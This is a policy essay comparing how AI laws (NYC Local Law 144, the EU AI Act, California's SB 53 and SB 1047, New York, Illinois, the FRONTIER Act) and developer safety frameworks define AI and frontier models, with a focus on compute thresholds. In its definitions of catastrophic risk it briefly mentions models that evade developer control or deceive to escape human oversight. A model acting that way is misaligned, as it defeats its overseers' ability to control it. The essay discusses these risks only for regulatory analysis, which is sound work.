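New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence about how employers respond to such a boundary. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Employers have had to comply since 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

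The law covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow both conditions. A computer must at least partly identify the inputs and their weights, which excludes a scorecard whose weights people chose. The law also applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who counts the score as one of several equal factors is outside the law, even if the tool learned everything from data.

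In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

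The low numbers do not show that hundreds of employers broke the law, because Wright and colleagues could not see which employers used a covered tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether they do. An employer with no report might have no tool, or one that its recruiters give little weight. It might also have replaced a learned model with hand-set weights, misunderstood the law or ignored it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The high impact ratios are also ambiguous because employers with worse results might have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply.

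A later official audit gives stronger reason to suspect violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement as ineffective. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its helpline did not reach the right department.

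Neither investigation shows that employers changed their software to avoid the law. Showing that would require records of which tools employers used before and after July 2023, and ideally internal messages explaining any change. Weak enforcement also gives employers less reason to pay for a new system, since they may not expect an inspection. Local Law 144 is good evidence that employers can stay silent when they decide for themselves whether a definition covers them, but weak evidence that an exclusion drives them to simpler methods.

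### Whether other laws are enough

Glauner and others reply that a bad rule-based system is a matter for the laws that already govern its use. Robodebt was illegal from the start, even without an AI law. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge recorded the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. Many of the scheme's victims eventually received compensation under ordinary law.

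But ordinary law took more than four years to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the government neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

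The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended considering a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Departments would explain in plain language how automated decisions work, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their business rules available to independent experts. The Commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. These recommendations apply whether or not a system is AI. They might not have stopped Robodebt, since the Ombudsman reviewed its rules and missed the problem, but publishing the rules would have let outside lawyers check them much sooner.

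Austria's data protection authority acted faster, using existing law. It stopped the AMS system in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. It objected that the project lacked a legal basis and amounted to prohibited automated profiling, so it did not have to decide whether a regression was AI.

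Data protection law stopped the system, but the Federal Administrative Court later rejected the authority's grounds for the ban. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* reports that the court held that the system did not make prohibited automated decisions, because advisers could override the score using other information. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* adds that the ruling came more than five years after the ban, when the AMS had already deleted the data and abandoned the project.

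The argument that other laws already cover rule-based software is strongest where a software rule conflicts with a clear statute that someone can enforce quickly. It is weaker where a system is formally lawful but treats people badly, or where the people affected do not know how it works. Duties to test, explain and publish could help in those cases, whether people wrote the rules or a computer learned them.

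### Defining the scope without the term AI

Legislators could impose such duties without defining AI. Schuett defends this approach by arguing that the term covers both systems that play games and systems that diagnose eye disease, and that no definition can be precise while including things with such different risks. Some lawyers answer that courts often interpret vague terms. Schuett replies that this only passes the problem to judges, who would have to draw the same line case by case.

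Schuett calls the definition in the first draft of the EU's AI Act an "empty shell", because lists of techniques and high-risk uses largely determined what the Act regulated. That criticism applies less to the final text, which dropped the list of techniques and relies on the word "infers", so the definition and its vagueness now matter more.

Under Schuett's alternative, a legislator starts with a specific risk and chooses terms that identify its causes. Two of the suggested terms, both from the GDPR, are the ability to make decisions without human involvement and the ability to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as effects on someone's income or job prospects. A law on "automated decisions about welfare debts" would have covered Robodebt regardless of how its programmers had produced the averaging rule.

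Schuett still considers technique relevant, saying that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning and suggesting that the EU distinguish between them. That distinction would be difficult to apply to the AMS score, because a regression that learns from the records of past jobseekers is a simple statistical method but also fits the paper's own definition of supervised learning.

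New York City had already tried a definition based on use. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) describes a law that set up a task force on city agencies' software and covered algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". The law mentioned machine learning only as an example, so it also covered hand-written rules. But it required only a survey and recommendations, so a broad definition imposed little burden. When the city later imposed audits on private employers, it chose the narrower wording of Local Law 144.

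Colorado's 2024 AI Act combined the two approaches. It concerned "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but applied only to systems that infer how to generate outputs. The state has since replaced it with a statute on automated decision-making technology. Maldonado groups that statute with California's rules on the same subject and says both depend on how people use a system, not how they build it.

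California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in 2025. They cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Calculators and spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making, so the rules would still cover a lender that replaced its loan officers' decisions with a scorecard in a spreadsheet. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by January 2027.

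A business can avoid these requirements by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A signature alone is not enough. Even reviewers with that authority may not use it. In Poland, where a computer also sorted unemployed people into three groups, staff changed fewer than one result in a hundred. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores addresses the same problem.

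A legislator therefore has to decide whether to cover only decisions made without people or all software that influences a decision, and this matters as much as deciding which techniques to cover.

| System | Excluding rule-based software, as in the EU's guidelines | Serious decisions made without human involvement | Software that influences serious decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Out | In, where the recipient did not respond | In |
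| AMS score | Disputed | Out, because advisers decided | In |
| Dutch risk model | In | Probably out, because staff reviewed the applications | In |
| Hiring scorecard with hand-set weights | Out | In only if no recruiter reviews the result | In |

The last column includes all four, but it would also include a spreadsheet that a bank manager consults before approving a loan. Legislators can limit the burden by listing only a few kinds of decision and by making the duties light for simple tools. They also have to choose who must comply. California's privacy rules apply to businesses, so a state agency could run a system like Robodebt without breaking them.

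A decision-based law covers a language model when a bank uses it to refuse loans, but not while its developer is still testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

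## How laws define a frontier model

Laws on frontier models impose some duties before anyone uses the model to make a decision. Legislators therefore need a definition that identifies a few systems before much is known about their capabilities. Most legislators have combined several tests, and training compute usually has the largest effect on which models the law covers.

### The tests in California's SB 53

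Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law defines its terms in layers, each narrower than the one before.

The broadest term is "artificial intelligence model". AGORA's copy of the statute defines it as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence its surroundings. The wording is close to the OECD's definition and to Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act. California did not add the EU's explanation about rules defined only by people, so the statute does not settle whether a medical expert system infers.

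In the next layer, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many tasks. The word "trained" excludes rule-based software, whatever "infer" means. The generality requirement is a broad capability test and excludes learning systems that do only one job.

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes), reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

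Finally, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

| System | Result under SB 53's definition of a frontier model |
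|---|---|
| Payroll calculator | Out, because it involves no training |
| Chess program | Out, because it involves no training |
| Medical expert system | Out, because it involves no training |
| Credit score | Out, because it does one task |
| Spam filter | Out, because it does one task |
| Large language model | In if its training took more than 10^26 operations |
| Agent | Depends on the model inside it |

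Dangerous capabilities appear in a different place, the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
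- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could already find in a substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model.

These capabilities determine what a large developer has to look for, but whether the law covers a model depends on how much computation was used to train it. The law therefore covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that is very poor at biology, but not one trained with 9 × 10^25 that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that California may then need more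 legislation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators narrowed an earlier version of the bill by removing foundation models below the compute threshold and merging a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They also removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology makes recommendations through a yearly review, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

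### Calculating training compute

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus during a calculation. Engineers can estimate the compute used to train a language model from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it processes during training, including repeats. Parameters are the values that training sets, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text.

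For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. It needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the values. This gives:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations is well below California's threshold but above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

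Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Yet the model was among the best with downloadable weights when it came out.

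A compute threshold counts only the operations used in training, so it excludes rule-based software without mentioning it. For example, a hand-written weather simulation running on a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would pass 10^26 operations after a little over three years, but its training compute would still be zero. In SB 53, the word "trained" already excludes such software, but some other definitions have relied on the threshold alone.

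### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model", which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes in full. The main one covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model that had such an ability met the definition even if safeguards had been added.

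The order required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for its reporting duties. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A developer could check this interim threshold with arithmetic, whereas the main definition required a judgement about what the model could do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remained in state laws. Maldonado argues that the figure never had a strong technical basis and notes that no model on the market had reached it when the order appeared.

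California's SB 1047 included a provision to keep the same figure from going out of date. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much in 2024. If better methods later allowed a developer to match such a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the bill would still have covered the new model.

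The clause would have required developers to compare their models with one that nobody was known to have built, since the first publicly known model above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3, was not released until February 2025. The clause's reference point was also fixed in 2024, so it would have covered more and more ordinary models as the technology improved.

After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The old clause could cover a model that fell below the compute threshold, but the final bill required a model to meet both the compute and cost thresholds. If prices had fallen enough for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations to cost $80 million, the final bill would not have covered the model. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but changing the cost threshold would have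 required a new statute.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. His objection to the definition still applies, though missing a dangerous small model matters less under SB 53 than it would have under the stricter SB 1047, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

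### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the AI systems discussed earlier, and defines them mostly by capability. A model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition includes models trained on large amounts of data, but does not strictly require such training.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Maldonado, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

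The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

In California, compute therefore settles whether a model is covered, while in the EU it mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Llama 3.1 is outside SB 53, but the EU presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Meta could now argue that a model from 2024 is far behind the best, and that argument gets easier to make each year.

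A general-purpose program written entirely by hand could in principle meet the EU's definition. Its training compute would be zero, so it would never trigger the presumption, and someone would have to assess its capabilities directly. The EU's frontier definition is therefore more open to rule-based software than California's, even though the EU's better-known definition of an AI system explicitly excludes it.

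### New York, Illinois and Congress

Unlike SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, and required a compute cost of at least $100 million. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The act had not yet taken effect, so developers never had to apply the original definition.

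Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act repeats California's definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and catastrophic risk almost word for word, along with the $500 million revenue threshold, but it takes its definition of AI from a state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. This difference has little effect because the narrower definitions of foundation and frontier models determine which models qualify.

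Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois mainly adds a duty to hire independent auditors every year. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, while the audits, safety frameworks and incident reports begin in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. WTOP News's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states represent about 40% of the US AI market. A developer that sells nationally will find it hard to avoid their shared definition.

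Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). They split it up and introduced its safety rules in July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The June draft defined AI with a list that mixed abilities and techniques, including systems "designed to think or act like a human". The July bill instead refers to a 2020 statute based on the OECD's older definition, under which even a payroll calculator might count as AI. This change has little effect on coverage, because the bill still applies only to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

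The bill differs more from the state laws in how it sorts developers. A large frontier developer must have had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large one must have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on training and development but earned $80 million would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California.

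*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would base duties on what a system can do. The bill's text doesn't quite support that description, since it assigns developers to tiers by compute, revenue and spending. As in California, the bill includes dangerous capabilities in its definition of catastrophic risk.

An official in the Department of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill would require the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The official could therefore stop covering models that no longer pose a catastrophic risk, but could not extend coverage to a dangerous model that needed less compute than the threshold.

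The bill's future is uncertain. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, which the July version would largely have overridden. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Several senators have drafted a rival bill, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

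| Definition | Compute test | Capabilities that affect coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, main definition | None, but tens of billions of parameters | Wide applicability and high performance at dangerous tasks |
| 2023 executive order, placeholder | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26 | Equivalent performance, as an alternative to the compute test |
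| SB 1047, final version | 10^26, plus a $100 million training cost | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | Generality, and abilities compared with the most advanced models |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Generality |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Generality |

### How well compute predicts capability

Legislators chose compute partly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that compute correlates more closely with performance than parameter count or data set size does, and is harder to manipulate. Developers can also estimate compute before training, so one that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations can prepare its safety framework while it is still buying chips.

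Outsiders find compute harder to check because many developers no longer publish the necessary figures. To find models above the EU's threshold, Epoch AI looked for ones that scored as well on benchmarks as models known to have passed it. It then estimated their training compute, though in several cases the developer had not provided enough information for a direct estimate. In those cases, it used capability to learn about compute, which reverses the regulators' practice of using compute as a proxy for capability. This is a smaller problem for regulators than for the public, because governments can demand developers' records.

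Compute becomes a weaker proxy for ability as training methods become more efficient. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a developer could match a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations with 8 × 10^25 a year later. The second model would have the same dangerous abilities but fall outside the state laws. A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it, though a company with the most advanced models has a strong commercial reason to exceed it.

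Distillation can produce a larger gap more quickly. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens written by a frontier model. The formula gives 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of California's threshold, although the small model may gain much of the larger model's ability. If the company also built the larger model, it is already a frontier developer, but its safety framework need not apply to the small one. A rival that paid for access to the larger model and trained on its answers could fall outside the law entirely. New York's original wording addressed this problem, but the amended version does not.

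It is less clear whether a frontier model still counts as one after a developer shrinks it in other ways, such as deleting some of its parameters or storing them with less precision. SB 53 adds the compute used for "material modifications" to that of the original run, so the smaller version probably still counts. A newly trained student model probably does not, because its developer did not modify an existing model.

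Training compute does not include the computation a model does when it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model works through a problem for 5 million tokens, it uses 10^18 operations and may solve something that it could not solve in a short answer. None of these operations count towards the threshold, and neither would any of the work that OpenAI's agents did to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

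Developers have reasons to use their chips this way. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 chips when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet in mid-2026 it still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Models improved greatly in that year. Either developers carried out larger runs without disclosing them, which makes compute harder for outsiders to verify, or much of the improvement came from something other than larger runs, which makes compute a worse guide to capability.

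### The number of covered models

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 models, if investment levelled off, to 528, if investment boomed and more companies took part. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

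Epoch AI's figures are extrapolations from May 2025 that assume training compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. They also count a model and its later variants as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model its makers built from it are a single entry. A law that required a separate report for each substantially modified version would produce more reports than the projections imply.

Maldonado uses the projections to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. That is a good reason not to call them all frontier models, but it overstates the burden on developers. SB 53 requires one safety framework per large developer, however many models it has, and the revenue threshold excludes small companies. If ten large developers made two hundred models, they would need ten frameworks, though each would have to cover more models.

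US export controls on supercomputers show how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. In 1994 the government generally set the threshold at 1,500 million theoretical operations per second. By 1999 desktop computers were fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer because the government restricted its export to some countries. The government had raised the main limit to 190,000 million by 2002, and it replaced the unit of measurement in 2006.

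The export controls mostly became too broad, because ordinary machines got faster. A training threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time, as more companies carry out large runs and others achieve similar results with small ones. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but make the second worse. Maldonado and Sexton therefore both want the federal government to adopt a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

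Another option is to set the compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's median projection is that about 11 notable models released in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A threshold at that level would cover few models, but developers would lose some of the advance notice that makes compute thresholds attractive, because they can't always know how much compute their rivals are using.

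## How developers' safety frameworks define the models they cover

Developers know more about their own models than any regulator does, including how each new model compares with the last. Their safety frameworks mostly use such comparisons, and rarely a fixed amount of compute, to decide which models to cover. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 made frameworks mandatory for large developers in California.

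### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "the most advanced models".

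This definition depends only on capability and sets no conditions on training, data or compute. It includes systems as well as models, so it can cover an agent together with its hand-written code. The comparison is hard to apply because the document doesn't name a test or a date. A company whose best model is slightly behind its rivals' could argue that it has no frontier AI, even if the model could help someone make a weapon.

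The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, no longer specifies a technique in its definition of frontier models. Its 2023 founding announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, described them as "large-scale machine-learning models" that surpass the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term "machine-learning" excluded rule-based software. The current definition, in *Our mission*, covers any general-purpose model that does better on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities than every other model "widely deployed for at least 12 months".

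Suppose the best model that has been widely available for a year scores 75 on a benchmark, and the best model today scores 90. A new model that scores 80 is a frontier model under the Forum's current definition, but it would not have met the 2023 definition and does not meet the Seoul one. Once the model that scored 90 has been available for a year, a new model will need to score more than 90. The standard therefore rises without anyone revising the text. Developers can also check whether a model meets the definition before they release it, because anyone can test a widely deployed model. The Forum uses the definition for membership, and made it broader than the state of the art so that more companies could contribute.

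### Google's comparison with its own models

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added a glossary that defines frontier models as models that are "trained on a large data set", display significant generality, can perform a wide range of tasks and have "high-impact capabilities". Their general reasoning and ability to act as agents must also nearly match or exceed those of other Google models.

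Much of this wording resembles the EU's AI Act, but Google leaves out the Act's compute figure and compares a new model with its own earlier models, whereas the EU compares it with the most advanced models from any company. If a company's previous best model scored 60 and a rival's scored 90, a new model that scored 65 would be covered under Google's kind of comparison but not under the Seoul one. Google's approach suits a safety policy better, because a model that trails its rivals can still be dangerous.

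The definition leaves a lot to Google's judgement. Almost any new model outperforms some older Google model, and the glossary does not specify which older models count. It also does not define "high-impact capabilities".

Google treats different versions of a model as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. It fully assesses a model before the first external release, but may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has gained enough ability to undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google's framework also allows, but does not require, lighter checks on models that are not at the frontier, to find out whether they need a full assessment. These checks could catch a small model that learned dangerous skills from a larger one.

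### OpenAI's two scopes

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses SB 53's definition of frontier models and the EU's definition of general-purpose models with systemic risk, rather than its own. Because the EU's compute threshold is lower, the framework can cover models that SB 53 does not. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, to some that OpenAI uses only internally.

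OpenAI's framework borrows legal definitions, so OpenAI doesn't have to rewrite it to keep it in line with the law. But if the European Commission raised its compute threshold, the framework could stop covering some models even though those models hadn't changed.

OpenAI also has an older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it says does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Version 2, from April 2025, covers a release or an update if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and OpenAI's existing safeguards do not already deal with the risks. Its examples include distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability. Of these policies, the Preparedness Framework comes closest to defining its scope by dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI has to judge what is plausible before it has fully tested the model.

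### Anthropic's change from effective compute to published analyses

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing for any model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it. This meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more computation. Suppose Anthropic last fully tested a model trained with 10^25 operations. It then trains a new model with 2 × 10^25, using better methods that make each operation twice as useful. The new model performs as well as the old one would have with 4 × 10^25 operations, so its effective compute has risen fourfold and it needs full testing, although its actual compute has only doubled. A law with a fixed compute threshold would not count the improvement from better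 methods.

The comparison was always with the last model that Anthropic had fully tested, so the company could not avoid testing by improving its models in small steps. If two successive models each tripled effective compute, the first would not need full testing but the second would, because it would have nine times the effective compute of the last fully tested model.

The rule relied on imprecise measures. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It measured the other improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

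Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no such number. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly released models, however small or weak. A report must also cover a model used only internally if the model could pose risks from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and those risks significantly exceed the ones from models in an earlier report. Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own is covered automatically.

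Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising them.

The two versions regulate different things, since 2.2 determined when Anthropic ran its full tests and 3.4 determines what it has to report. Still, by dropping the number, the newer policy covers every public model, including those that a compute threshold would miss. But outsiders can't calculate whether an internal model's risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones, so they have to rely on Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains how it covers unreleased models and identifies one model only as "Model 2".

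### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR quotes Meta's framework, which sets thresholds by how far "frontier AI" would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. Amazon's requires safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses a critical capability threshold. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and xAI describes numerical thresholds for its models.

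These passages cover the capabilities of models a company is already assessing, and they leave open which models it has to assess. All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, so they share the commitments' definition of frontier AI, including its uncertain comparison with the most advanced models.

### No explicit exclusion of rule-based software

| Document | Capability wording | Training wording | Compute figure | Comparison with other models | Explicit exclusion of rule-based software |
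|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Highly capable and general-purpose | None | None | The most advanced models | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Wide variety of tasks | "Machine-learning models" | None | The most advanced existing models | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | General-purpose | None | None | Models widely deployed for at least 12 months | No |
| Google, version 3.1 | Generality and high-impact capabilities | "Trained on a large data set" | None | Other Google models | No |
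| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Generality, plus high-impact capabilities under EU law | Trained on broad data, under California law | 10^26 in California; 10^25 as a presumption in the EU | The most advanced models, under EU law | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Performance in risky subjects | Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements | A fourfold rise in effective compute | The last fully tested model | No |
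| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None for public models; greater risk for internal ones | None | None | Models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed | No |

None of these definitions explicitly excludes rule-based software. Neither do the passages that METR quotes from the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

The words "trained on" in Google's definition, and in the California definition that OpenAI borrows, have the same effect as an explicit exclusion of rule-based software. Google does not have to check, as the EU does for AI systems, whether people alone defined the rules. The spam filter was trained, but it fails Google's requirements for a large data set and for generality.

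A definition that doesn't mention training could in theory cover a program written entirely by hand. Such a program would arguably count as frontier AI under the Seoul commitments if it matched the best language models across many tasks. The word "model" doesn't necessarily imply training, since weather forecasters also use it for equations that people wrote, and the commitments cover "systems" as well. No hand-written program comes close to matching those language models, so the omission makes no practical difference at present.

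Hand-written code still matters when developers test a covered model. Google tries to test its models with suitable supporting software, to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. The highest of OpenAI's three tiers for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model", which is close to an agent. A developer can therefore use training to define which models its framework covers and still assess what a trained model can do with hand-written tools.

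### Scope and capability thresholds

A framework's scope determines which models the developer must check, and its capability thresholds determine what the developer must do if a check finds a dangerous ability. People often confuse the two, partly because laws also use "threshold" for the amount of compute that brings a model into scope.

SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and capability thresholds. To count as a frontier model, a model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, among other conditions. The law then requires a large developer to describe its own thresholds for deciding whether the model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should similarly define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A model that has reached none of its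 developer's tiers is still within the scope of the law.

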